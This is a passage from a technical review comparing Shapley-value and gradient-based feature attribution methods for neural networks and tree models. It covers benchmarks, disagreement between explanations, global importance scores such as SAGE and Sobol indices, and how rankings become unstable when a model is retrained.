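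Cedro and Chlebus also checked whether positive scores tend to fall inside the outline and negative scores outside it. For IG and GradientSHAP, the result was nearly the same as for a random map, so the sign of a pixel's score was almost no help in telling whether the pixel was inside the outline.

The pneumothorax results are the hardest to interpret. Most of the networks classified the X-rays reasonably well, with scores between 0.77 and 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but every method's maps missed the marked regions almost completely. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on something outside those regions. If so, the maps could be faithful even though the networks are untrustworthy. But the regions are tiny, averaging 709 pixels, which is less than three 16 × 16 patches, and the maps may have missed them even if the networks used them. Hiding the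 marked region and running the network again would help show which explanation is right.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

None of these studies compares accurate Shapley values with carefully computed gradient scores on equal terms. A fair comparison would need the same network and regions for every method. For IG, this means adding up the signed pixel scores within each region.

The removal rule is harder to match. ViT Shapley removes a patch by making the network ignore it, so no particular image represents the patch's absence, whereas IG needs a baseline image. Covert and colleagues found that a classifier they fine-tuned on images with patches set to zero handled missing patches about as well as one trained to ignore them. Researchers could use that classifier for every method, with zero as both the replacement for missing patches and IG's baseline.

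The methods would also need to explain the same output, either logits or probabilities. They should use the same amount of computation, and the number of times each method runs the network is a better measure of that than running time. Nishankar and colleagues report an average of 21 milliseconds for SmoothGrad and 32 for a plain gradient, even though SmoothGrad computes many gradients. Reporting the scores at several amounts of computation, including one large enough for KernelSHAP to converge, would separate how much computation an estimate needs from how good the estimated quantity is.

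Patch deletion would still favour Shapley values by design, so the researchers should also test small pixel changes. If ViT Shapley's lead on deletion shrank once IG had the same baseline and enough points, part of its existing lead would have come from the set-up.

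## Which family does better on tabular data?

Tabular data, such as loan applications, avoids some of the problems that photographs cause. Each column already has a meaning, so nobody has to group pixels into patches, and there are often few enough columns to calculate Shapley values exactly. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* for a dataset with seven features by running KernelSHAP on all 128 coalitions.

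For models built from decision trees, which are common on tabular data, Shapley-style scores are the clear choice because gradients don't work. For neural networks and logistic regression, studies disagree about which family is better, mostly because they compare the scores with different things.

### Trees, categories and units

The output of a tree model changes in steps. Suppose a collection of trees adds 0.01 to the probability of refusal for every full $500 of debt, and an applicant owes $10,200. The debt has raised the probability by 0.20, which matches its Shapley value against a baseline of no debt, but the slope is zero. An analyst could estimate a slope by changing the debt and running the model again, but the estimate would depend on the size of the change. Adding $100 has no effect, adding $300 raises the probability by 0.01, and adding $1,000 raises it by 0.02.

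Krishna and colleagues therefore left out gradient methods when they explained random forests and boosted trees. Naretto, Bodria and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods*, tested two kinds of boosted trees and a logistic regression, also without gradient methods. They removed features in order of score and correlated the scores with the effect on the model's performance. For one of the boosted-tree models, trained on census data, the correlation averaged 0.44 for SHAP and 0.10 for LIME. This is evidence that SHAP measures influence more faithfully than LIME for such models, at least when influence means the effect of removing a feature.

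Gradients are hard to interpret for categorical features, even in a neural network. A housing column with the values "own", "rent" and "free" usually becomes three columns of zeros and ones. For an applicant who owns a home, the gradient for "rent" measures the effect of raising that column slightly above zero while "own" stays at one, a combination that no real applicant has. A Shapley method can avoid this by treating the three columns as one feature and replacing them together.

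Slopes also depend on units, so researchers usually standardise each column by dividing it by its standard deviation. This makes income and age comparable but causes a problem for categories. Suppose two categories each add 1 to an applicant's refusal score, but one applies to half of applicants and the other to 1%. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1, so after standardising, the slope for the common category is about five times as large. Shapley values with marginal removal rank the categories in the opposite order, giving an applicant in both 0.5 for the common one and 0.99 for the rare one.

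### A benchmark with known formulas

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compares the two families on three artificial tasks, each with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. A formula gives every class a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after adding some noise. In the linear task, the scores are weighted sums of five features. The "sparse" task uses curved functions of five features, such as sin(x0) + x1², and the "interaction" task uses products of features, such as x0x1 + x2. The remaining features are irrelevant.

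Katakam trained a neural network on each task and compared each method's scores with reference scores derived from the formula. The table gives the average rank correlation over four repetitions, each with new data and a new network. SHAP here means DeepSHAP, and AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method.

| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction | Time for 1,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | about 33 seconds |
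| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 2 seconds |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.01 seconds |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 15 seconds |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.02 to 0.1 seconds |

SHAP beat IG and gradient × input on all three tasks. It also assigned less of its total score to irrelevant features. On the linear task, their share was 16% for SHAP, compared with 25% for IG and 30% for gradient × input. But SHAP is slow, and would take about nine hours to explain a million predictions.

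The correlations look low partly because of how the test counts ties. In the linear task, 15 of the 20 features tie at zero in the reference. A method that ranked the other five perfectly but gave the irrelevant ones tiny, unequal scores would have a correlation of only 0.76. If the reference for the sparse task uses only the winning class's formula, as it does for the linear task, just two or three features have non-zero scores. The same calculation then gives a maximum correlation between 0.52 and 0.62, so SHAP's 0.511 may be close to the best possible.

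### Does the reference describe the network?

Katakam's reference is gradient × input applied to the formula that produced the data, but the methods explain a trained network, which could differ a lot from that formula. The networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data even though the labels contained random noise. A formula based only on the relevant features would not be expected to fit that noise, so the networks probably used irrelevant features to memorise some of the labels. A faithful method would then give those features some credit, which this test counts as an error. Katakam scored only correct predictions because a network may use the wrong features when it makes a mistake, but it can also use them when its prediction is correct.

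A second problem is that the labels depend only on the differences between the class scores. Suppose x1 has a weight of 2 in all three formulas. Raising x1 then raises every class's score equally and never changes the label, so a network doesn't need x1 to predict the label, but the reference could still rank it first. Katakam drew the weights at random, so they would almost never match exactly, but any part of a feature's effect that all the classes share causes the same kind of error.

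The reference also has a form that neither IG nor the Shapley value would match exactly. If a class's score is x2x3 + x4, with x2 = x3 = 1.2 and x4 = 1, then gradient × input gives 1.44 each to x2 and x3 and 1 to x4. With a baseline of zero, IG and the Shapley value both split the product, giving 0.72 each to x2 and x3 and 1 to x4, so x4 ranks first instead of last. The form of the reference should have helped gradient × input, yet that method did worst of the three, so the form doesn't explain SHAP's lead.

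Averaging is a more likely explanation. DeepSHAP compares each input with 200 others, IG averages slopes along one path, and gradient × input uses the slope at a single point. More averaging smooths out the network's irregularities, which brings the scores closer to the formula but not necessarily closer to what the network does. AGOP-IxG also filters each gradient through a summary of the gradients over the whole training set, keeping only the directions in which the network responds strongly. Its high scores are therefore poor evidence of faithfulness, because the filter could remove features that are irrelevant to the formula but that the network used. The results are more useful to someone who wants to learn about the process that generated the data.

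Katakam also ran ROAR on two real datasets, one for predicting income from census data and one for predicting credit card defaults. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy (lower is better), averaged over removals of up to half of the features.

| Dataset | Before removal | SHAP | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 81.5% | 79.5% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
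| Credit card default | 77.4% | 75.1% | 76.3% | 76.7% |

The gradient methods did slightly better on the first dataset and SHAP on the second. Katakam concludes that the methods find comparably important features, but the test was unlikely to detect a difference between them. On the census data, accuracy rose to about 82% after removing the top 5% to 10% of features, which suggests that other columns contained the same information. In the credit data, about 78% of customers did not default, so always predicting "no default" would have been slightly more accurate than the original network.

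### Weights or contributions?

In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) found the opposite order. They explained logistic regressions and used the coefficients as the correct answer, so that answer at least describes the model. One of their datasets, HELOC, covers applications for loans secured on a home. The table gives rank correlations with the coefficients over 1,000 predictions.

| Method | HELOC | Census income |
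|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.876 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.319 |
| Gradient × input | 0.291 | 0.215 |

Coefficients are slopes, so the gradient must match them, as in the similar test by Potyka and colleagues. IG's perfect score is more surprising, because IG normally multiplies each average slope by the feature's distance from its baseline. IG could match the coefficients for every applicant only if the benchmark left out that multiplication. The version of IG in this benchmark is therefore closer to a plain gradient than to the method Katakam tested.

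A linear model is enough to show why the two studies disagree. Suppose the output is 3x1 + x2, both features average 0, and an applicant has x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 2.

| Quantity | x1 | x2 | Who uses it as the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 1 | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Weight × distance from average | 0.6 | 2 | Katakam |

The gradient gives the first row, while the Shapley value and IG with the average as its baseline both give the second. Each method would score perfectly in one study and rank the features in the wrong order in the other, even though it calculated its own quantity exactly.

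Agarwal and colleagues also ran a test without a reference. They added a little random noise to the features that each method ranked highest and measured how far the predicted probability moved. On HELOC, it moved by an average of 0.076 with the gradient's ranking, 0.045 with SHAP's and 0.039 with a random one. They conclude that plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME are the most faithful to the model. This is correct for small changes to the features, where Potyka and colleagues proved that the gradient is the only accurate set of scores. A deletion test makes large changes, so it would favour SHAP instead.

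A lender who wants to know which small correction to an application would change its score most should use the gradient, if the model is smooth. This fits the finding by Bilodeau and colleagues that gradients sometimes beat SHAP and IG at such questions on tabular data. A lender who wants to know what set an applicant apart from the average one should use Shapley values or IG.

### Correlated columns

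Columns in real tables are often correlated. Fluri (2024), in *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks*, used simulations to test how this affects several methods. In the simplest case, the outcome depends on a weighted sum of 20 features plus noise, with random whole-number weights between −10 and 10. Fluri trained a small network, averaged each feature's scores over the test data, and calculated the fraction of the variation in the true weights that these averages explained. The table gives the mean of 100 repetitions.

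| Method | Weak correlations only | Strong correlations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.223 | 0.146 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.129 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.183 | 0.126 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.236 | 0.174 |

Every method did worse when Fluri allowed strong correlations. Shapley sampling scored higher than IG in both columns, but results varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the order could easily differ for any one network. Adding ten features that did not affect the outcome, while keeping correlations weak, lowered scores less, to 0.153 for IG and 0.174 for Shapley sampling.

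Lower accuracy doesn't account for the decline, since the networks explained 61% of the variation in new outcomes when strong correlations were allowed and only 50% when correlations were weak. Correlated features let a network predict well with the wrong weights. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a test based on the formula that generated the data can then mark a correct explanation of the network as wrong.

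Even with weak correlations, the networks explained much less than the possible 86%, so they hadn't fully learned the formula. Averaging signed scores also puts all the methods at a disadvantage, as it did in Xie and Al-Moubayed's test, because positive and negative contributions largely cancel. The low values in the table are therefore weak evidence that the individual scores were wrong.

### Ten evaluations for seven features

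*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse result for KernelSHAP. The paper ranks nine methods on ten tests of faithfulness, including deletion and insertion. When the task was to predict a wholesale customer's sales channel from seven features, KernelSHAP had an average rank of 8.9, where 9 is the worst possible, compared with 5.2 for IG and 4.9 for plain gradients.

But KernelSHAP used only ten samples per explanation. For a problem of the same size, Krishna and colleagues used all 128 coalitions, which gives exact Shapley values and takes almost no time to compute. Sampling error therefore probably explains much of the poor result. It may not explain all of it, because LIME also used only ten samples and had an average rank of 2.7.

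On the other tabular task, predicting a person's age group from health data, the average ranks were closer, at 3.9 for KernelSHAP and 2.8 for both IG and plain gradients. Even this gap means little, because ranking turns tiny differences in score into whole places. On four of the ten tests, all eight established methods had the same result to three decimal places, and their insertion scores ranged only from 0.814 to 0.821. The method that Guo and colleagues propose came first on both tasks, but they trained it partly to do well on the kind of correlation that several of the tests measure.

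### When two explanations conflict

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. The interviewees expected the methods to agree on which features mattered most, their order of importance and the direction of their effects, but not on the exact numbers.

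Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. For example, suppose one method ranks the top three reasons for a refusal as default (+), debts (+) and income (−), and another ranks them as debts (+), default (+) and income (+).

| Measure | What it calculates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that are on both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that are also in the same position | 1/3 |
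| Sign agreement | Share on both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two orders | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both methods put in the same order | 2/3 |

They applied the measures to six methods on two tabular datasets, one of loan applicants in Germany and one of defendants whom COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool, had rated as likely or unlikely to reoffend. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, which has 20 features, compared with seven in the COMPAS data.

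Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with IG, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The biggest split was therefore between methods that measure slopes and methods that measure contributions, and it separated some gradient methods from others.

The methods also disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models make it harder for each method to find the true explanation, which assumes there is only one. Slopes and contributions also differ more when a function is curved, so even two accurate methods would disagree more often.

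In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When they thought two explanations disagreed, they could choose one to rely on or say that it depended. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input 7.0%. Yet the two methods had almost identical results on HELOC in the tests by Agarwal and colleagues. For a linear model in which every feature averages zero, they give the same scores.

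The participants' reasons had little to do with the network. About a third cited a method's theory or how recent its paper was, another third preferred the explanation that matched their intuition, and 23% said LIME and SHAP were better for tabular data. One person noted that gradient × input marked only age and race as important, and suggested this could be a sign of biased data. If the network did rely on age and race, an auditor would need an explanation that showed this, even if the explanation looked implausible.

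A few participants gave better reasons. One saw no reason to believe that a gradient held "anywhere other than very locally", which is a good argument against using it to predict the effect of large changes. But among the 14 who had encountered conflicting explanations in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb, and only 14% suggested measuring faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods give similar explanations of them. This could make the explanations less confusing, but it changes the model, and it can't resolve conflicting explanations of a model already in use.

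With a small table, the user can often settle the conflict between explanations by running the model. One interviewee had seen one explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and another in which it counted against refusal. Removing the bankruptcy from the application and rerunning the model would show which was right for that applicant. With seven features, the user could also repeat the comparison for all 64 combinations of the other six, with each either present or absent. If the bankruptcy raised the score in some combinations and lowered it in others, both explanations could be accurate.

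## Do local scores add up to a feature's global influence?

If a bankruptcy raises the refusal score for some applicants and lowers it for others, a lender may still want one number for how much the model relies on bankruptcies overall. The usual way to get one is to compute the feature's local score for many applicants, drop the signs and take the average:

Φi = E|φi(X)|,

where φi(X) is feature i's score for a random member of the population. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, list studies from many sciences that rank features this way, and note that researchers often discard the features with the lowest averages.

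Dropping the signs is necessary because, with conditional removal, each feature's signed scores average to exactly zero. This happens because knowing a feature's value changes the expected output for individuals but not its average over the population. Signed scores also average to zero with marginal removal if the features are independent.

A feature's average absolute SHAP value doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers the output. Take the model x1 + 2x2x3, where each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. All three features have an average absolute SHAP value of 1. Raising x1 always raises the output, but raising x2 raises it when x3 is 1 and lowers it when x3 is −1.

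The average also doesn't show how a feature's influence is spread across patients. Suppose a rare allergy adds 1 to the risk score of one patient in 100, and a common trait adds 0.04 to the scores of half of patients. With marginal removal, both features average about 0.02, although the allergy adds 25 times as much to the score of a patient who has it.

Some studies also rescale the scores before averaging them. Katakam made each prediction's scores add up to 1, so a prediction that barely differs from the baseline counts as much as one that differs greatly.

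### A score of zero for the only feature that matters

Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that, with marginal removal, it is not safe to discard a feature because its average absolute SHAP value is zero. The scores depend partly on inputs that never occur. Their counterexample uses data that lie on a ring, but a smaller one shows the same problem.

Suppose a model computes x1(1 − 4x2²), and only the inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) occur, equally often. The output equals x1 on all four, so x1 alone is enough to reproduce every real prediction. At the input (1, 0), if x1 is added first, x2 takes random values from the population. Half the time x2 is 0 and the output is 1; otherwise x2 is ±1 and the output is −3. Adding x1 therefore lowers the expected output from 0 to −1. If x1 is added second, it raises the expected output from 0 to 1. The two effects cancel, so x1 scores 0. It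 also scores 0 at the other three inputs, so its global score is 0 and x2 receives all the attribution.

To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores. The shuffled data include combinations such as (1, 1), where x1 scores −2, and x1's average absolute score rises to 0.5. They prove that if a feature's average absolute score on shuffled data is zero, the output doesn't depend on that feature for any combination of the values in the data. If the average is small, removing the feature can have only a limited effect. A version of this guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, no matter how roughly it approximates the exact Shapley values.

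The guarantee covers only the features that the procedure discards. In the example, x2 also averages 0.5 on shuffled data, so the procedure would keep it even though it isn't needed for any prediction on real data.

### Dividing the model's accuracy

None of these averages involves the true outcomes, so they can't show whether a feature makes the predictions better or worse. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed a score that does. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) applies the Shapley formula to the value function

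v(S) = E[ℓ(f∅, Y)] − E[ℓ(fS(XS), Y)].

Here Y is the true outcome and ℓ is a measure of error, such as squared error. fS(XS) is the model's expected output given the features in S, and f∅ is its average output. So v(S) is the reduction in error from knowing the features in S, and the SAGE scores add up to the reduction from knowing all the features.

Suppose a model predicts x1 + x2 but the outcome is just x1, because it has learned to use an irrelevant column. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

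| Features known | Expected output | Mean squared error | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 | x1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | x2 | 2 | −1 |
| x1 and x2 | x1 + x2 | 1 | 0 |

Whichever feature is added first, x1 reduces the error by 1 and x2 increases it by 1, so their SAGE scores are 1 and −1. If both features are normally distributed, their average absolute SHAP values are both about 0.80. These equal values correctly reflect the features' effects on the output, but they don't show that the model would be better without x2.

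Local Shapley values add up to a feature's global SAGE score if they explain the error of each prediction. Because the Shapley value is linear, the SAGE score is the signed average of these local values. Computing SAGE this way is slow, however. Covert and colleagues needed 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations as when they estimated the global score directly.

"Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures" tested SAGE on five datasets by training new models on several thousand groups of features and correlating each model's error with the total score of the features it used. SAGE had the strongest correlation on three datasets, but usually by very little. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, its correlation was 0.994, compared with 0.992 for shuffling one feature at a time. Removing one feature and retraining did much worse on handwritten digits,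 where neighbouring pixels can replace each other. The comparison left out average absolute SHAP values, so it doesn't show how much SAGE improves on them.

SAGE can also reveal faulty data. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month column in the bank's test data by one, that column's SAGE score fell sharply.

SAGE is defined using conditional removal, so it can credit a feature that the model ignores. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) adds that most features then get a score above zero, which makes it hard to choose a short list. But Covert and colleagues' sampling algorithm uses marginal removal.

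The highest-scoring features also aren't always the best ones to keep. Suppose two identical columns together reduce the error by 1, and a third, unrelated column reduces it by 0.4. The Shapley scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so keeping the top two gives the same information twice. Keeping one copy and the third column would reduce the error by 1.4. Sarpong and Commey cite similar counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen to warn that Shapley's axioms don't make a score suitable for selecting features.

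### Dividing the variance

Shapley effects measure influence on the output, without using the true outcomes. Their value function is

v(S) = Var(E[f(X) | XS]),

which is how much the expected output varies between people when only the features in S are known. The scores add up to the variance of the output, and researchers usually report them as shares of it. In the model x1 + x2 above, each feature gets half, even though x2 makes the predictions worse. If the model is the best possible predictor under squared error, Shapley effects and SAGE are identical, because the variance that a feature explains in the output is then also the error that it removes.

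An older way to divide the variance uses Sobol indices. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, explain that a function of independent features splits into parts that depend on one feature, on two features together, and so on. The variances of these parts add up to the total variance, V. A feature's total Sobol index is the share of V from all the parts involving that feature. An interaction between two features counts in full for both, so the indices can add up to more than 1. Shapley effects instead divide each interaction equally among the features involved.

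Estimating either quantity can take a great many runs of the model. Averaging squared gradients is much cheaper:

νi = E[(∂f/∂xi)²].

Squaring stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling. Backpropagation gives all the slopes for at most four to six times the cost of running the function. If the features are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then

total Sobol index of feature i ≤ νi / (π²V).

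The inequality holds because a function whose slope is small almost everywhere can't vary much between 0 and 1. For the model x1 + 0.1x2, the inequality limits x2's Sobol index to at most 1.2%, and the true value is 1.0%. With a limit that low, an engineer could safely hold x2 fixed without computing the index.

A large average gradient, on the other hand, doesn't imply a large share of the variance. Take the function

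f(x1, x2) = x1 + 0.1 sin(20πx2),

which rises steadily with x1 and has a small, rapid ripple in x2.

| Global score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute SHAP value | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Shapley effect, as a share of the variance | 94% | 6% |
| Average absolute gradient | 1 | 4 |
| Average squared gradient, ν | 1 | 19.7 |
| Upper limit on the total Sobol index | 1.15 | 22.6 |

The gradient averages rank x2 first, while the other scores rank x1 first. Moving x2 from 0 to 0.01 raises the output by 0.059, about six times as much as the same move in x1. But changing x2 can move the output by at most 0.2, while changing x1 can move it by 1. Even when averaged over the population, the gradient doesn't measure the effect of large changes. The upper limits are correct but useless here, since an index can never exceed 1.

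Kucherenko and Iooss conclude that the two rankings are similar only for linear or nearly linear models. The tightness of the limit also depends on the distribution of the features. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) extended the limit to a broad class of distributions. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) gives an example with two normally distributed features where the limit equals the true index. However, *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) points out that no such limit exists for some distributions with many extreme values.

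### How much data do global scores need?

Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, tested whether SAGE and Shapley effects can find the relevant features in four artificial datasets where those features are known. They measured the amount of data as the number of examples in the smaller class divided by the number of features. For each dataset, they drew 100 random resamples, selected the top-scoring features each time, and checked whether the selections were correct and how stable they were. The maximum stability is 1, and they call anything above 0.75 excellent.

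| Model | Examples per feature | SAGE stability | Shapley effects stability | Did they find the right features? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5 | 0.74 | 0.81 | Not consistently |
| Logistic regression | 18 | 0.82 | 0.85 | Relatively often |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 100 | 0.74 | 0.73 | Almost never |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 200 | 0.81 | 0.83 | Most of the time |

Average absolute SHAP values were compared only for XGBoost. They rarely identified the right features, even with 200 examples per feature, and their stability was 0.69. This is direct evidence that averaging local scores can be worse than using a score that is global by definition, at least for selecting features.

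XGBoost separated the classes perfectly in these tests, so accurate predictions did not guarantee that the correct features were selected. The thresholds are only rough guides because Wallsberger and colleagues compared just two amounts of data for each model, and for logistic regression the dataset with more examples per feature also had far fewer features to choose from. They also defined the "right" features as those that generated the data, which were not necessarily those the model used.

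### Retraining can reverse the ranking

Even with plenty of data, a global ranking may change when the model is retrained. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are closely correlated and predict default equally well. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, while another may produce an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the ratio.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no single ranking can then have all three of the following properties:

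- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher global score than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other. (This is unrelated to the completeness axiom.)

The proof starts from the fact that a complete ranking must put either income or the ratio first. If it puts income first, then because the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the model that relies mostly on the ratio. But the ratio has a higher score for that model, so the ranking isn't faithful to it. The same argument works if the ratio comes first.

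To see how often this happens, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature scored higher. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 77%.

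The paper's introduction describes this as the "most important feature" changing in 68% of datasets, but the survey counted any dataset where at least one pair of features swapped places, even near the bottom of the ranking. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could swap, which may partly explain why the rate was 35% for those with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

For some pairs of features, the order is close to random. On a breast cancer dataset, the measurements "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and their order had a flip rate of 48%, out of a maximum of 50%. Each of those models had its own train-test split, which added to the disagreement. In that dataset, 37% of all pairs were unstable when the split varied and 23% when it was fixed. The flips also require some randomness in training. When XGBoost used every row and column for every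 tree, all 50 models produced the same ranking.

Correlation between two features isn't enough on its own to flip their importance ranking from one model to another. In loan data from Lending Club, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and every model ranked the two in the same order.

Retraining affects local scores too. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with several correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the refused applicants, the top reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used.

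Scores that are global by definition can also be unstable. On the breast cancer data, 92% of pairs were unstable with SAGE, compared with 41% with TreeSHAP. Caraker and colleagues used an approximation of SAGE, so sampling error may explain part of the difference.

### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Since the three properties can't all hold, Caraker and colleagues give up ordering every pair. Their method, DASH, trains M models with different seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages the results over the models. For each pair of features, it then calculates

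Z = |mean difference| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M).

If Z is below 1.96, the two features count as tied. For example, suppose that over 25 models, income scores 0.02 higher than the debt ratio on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.10. Then Z is 0.02 / (0.10 / 5) = 1, and the lender should report a tie.

In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate among correlated features from 18.7% to 3.7%. The two breast cancer measurements were harder to separate. Their flip rate was still 30% with 25 models and reached zero only with 50. But Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models in all, so they had no second set of 50 to compare with the first. Their formula suggests that this pair needs about 120 models.

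The averaged ranking describes what a training procedure tends to produce, not any one of the models. That is useful to a scientist who wants a finding others can reproduce. But if a lender refused an applicant using a model that relies mostly on income, it can't truthfully explain the decision with an average over 24 other models it never used. The relevant scores are those of the model it did use, and they aren't wrong just because another model's scores would have pointed to a different reason.

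### Limits of the impossibility result

The short proof needs only two models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders, but the paper's numerical predictions need much stronger assumptions. For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues assume that a feature's score is proportional to how often the trees split on it, and that the first feature chosen from a correlated group takes a fixed share of the splits. They derive that the first feature's score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the others', where ρ is the correlation. For ρ = 0.9 the formula gives 5.3, but the ratios they measured ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. They describe such figures as order-of-magnitude predictions. They also checked the results with Lean, a computer proof checker, which confirms that the formula follows from the assumptions but not that real trees satisfy them.

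The paper also misstates an earlier theorem, claiming that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness (scores that add up) and linearity "cannot coexist". SHAP and IG satisfy both. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on what scores with both properties can predict. The mistake doesn't affect the new proof, which uses neither property.

The most important limit is that this proof calls a ranking faithful if it matches the model's own scores, whether or not those scores reflect what the model does. Raskutti and colleagues point out that a conclusion can be stable and still be based on the wrong notion of relevance. For example, if every training run produced the model x1(1 − 4x2²), a ranking that put x2 above x1 would have all three properties, even though every real prediction equals x1.
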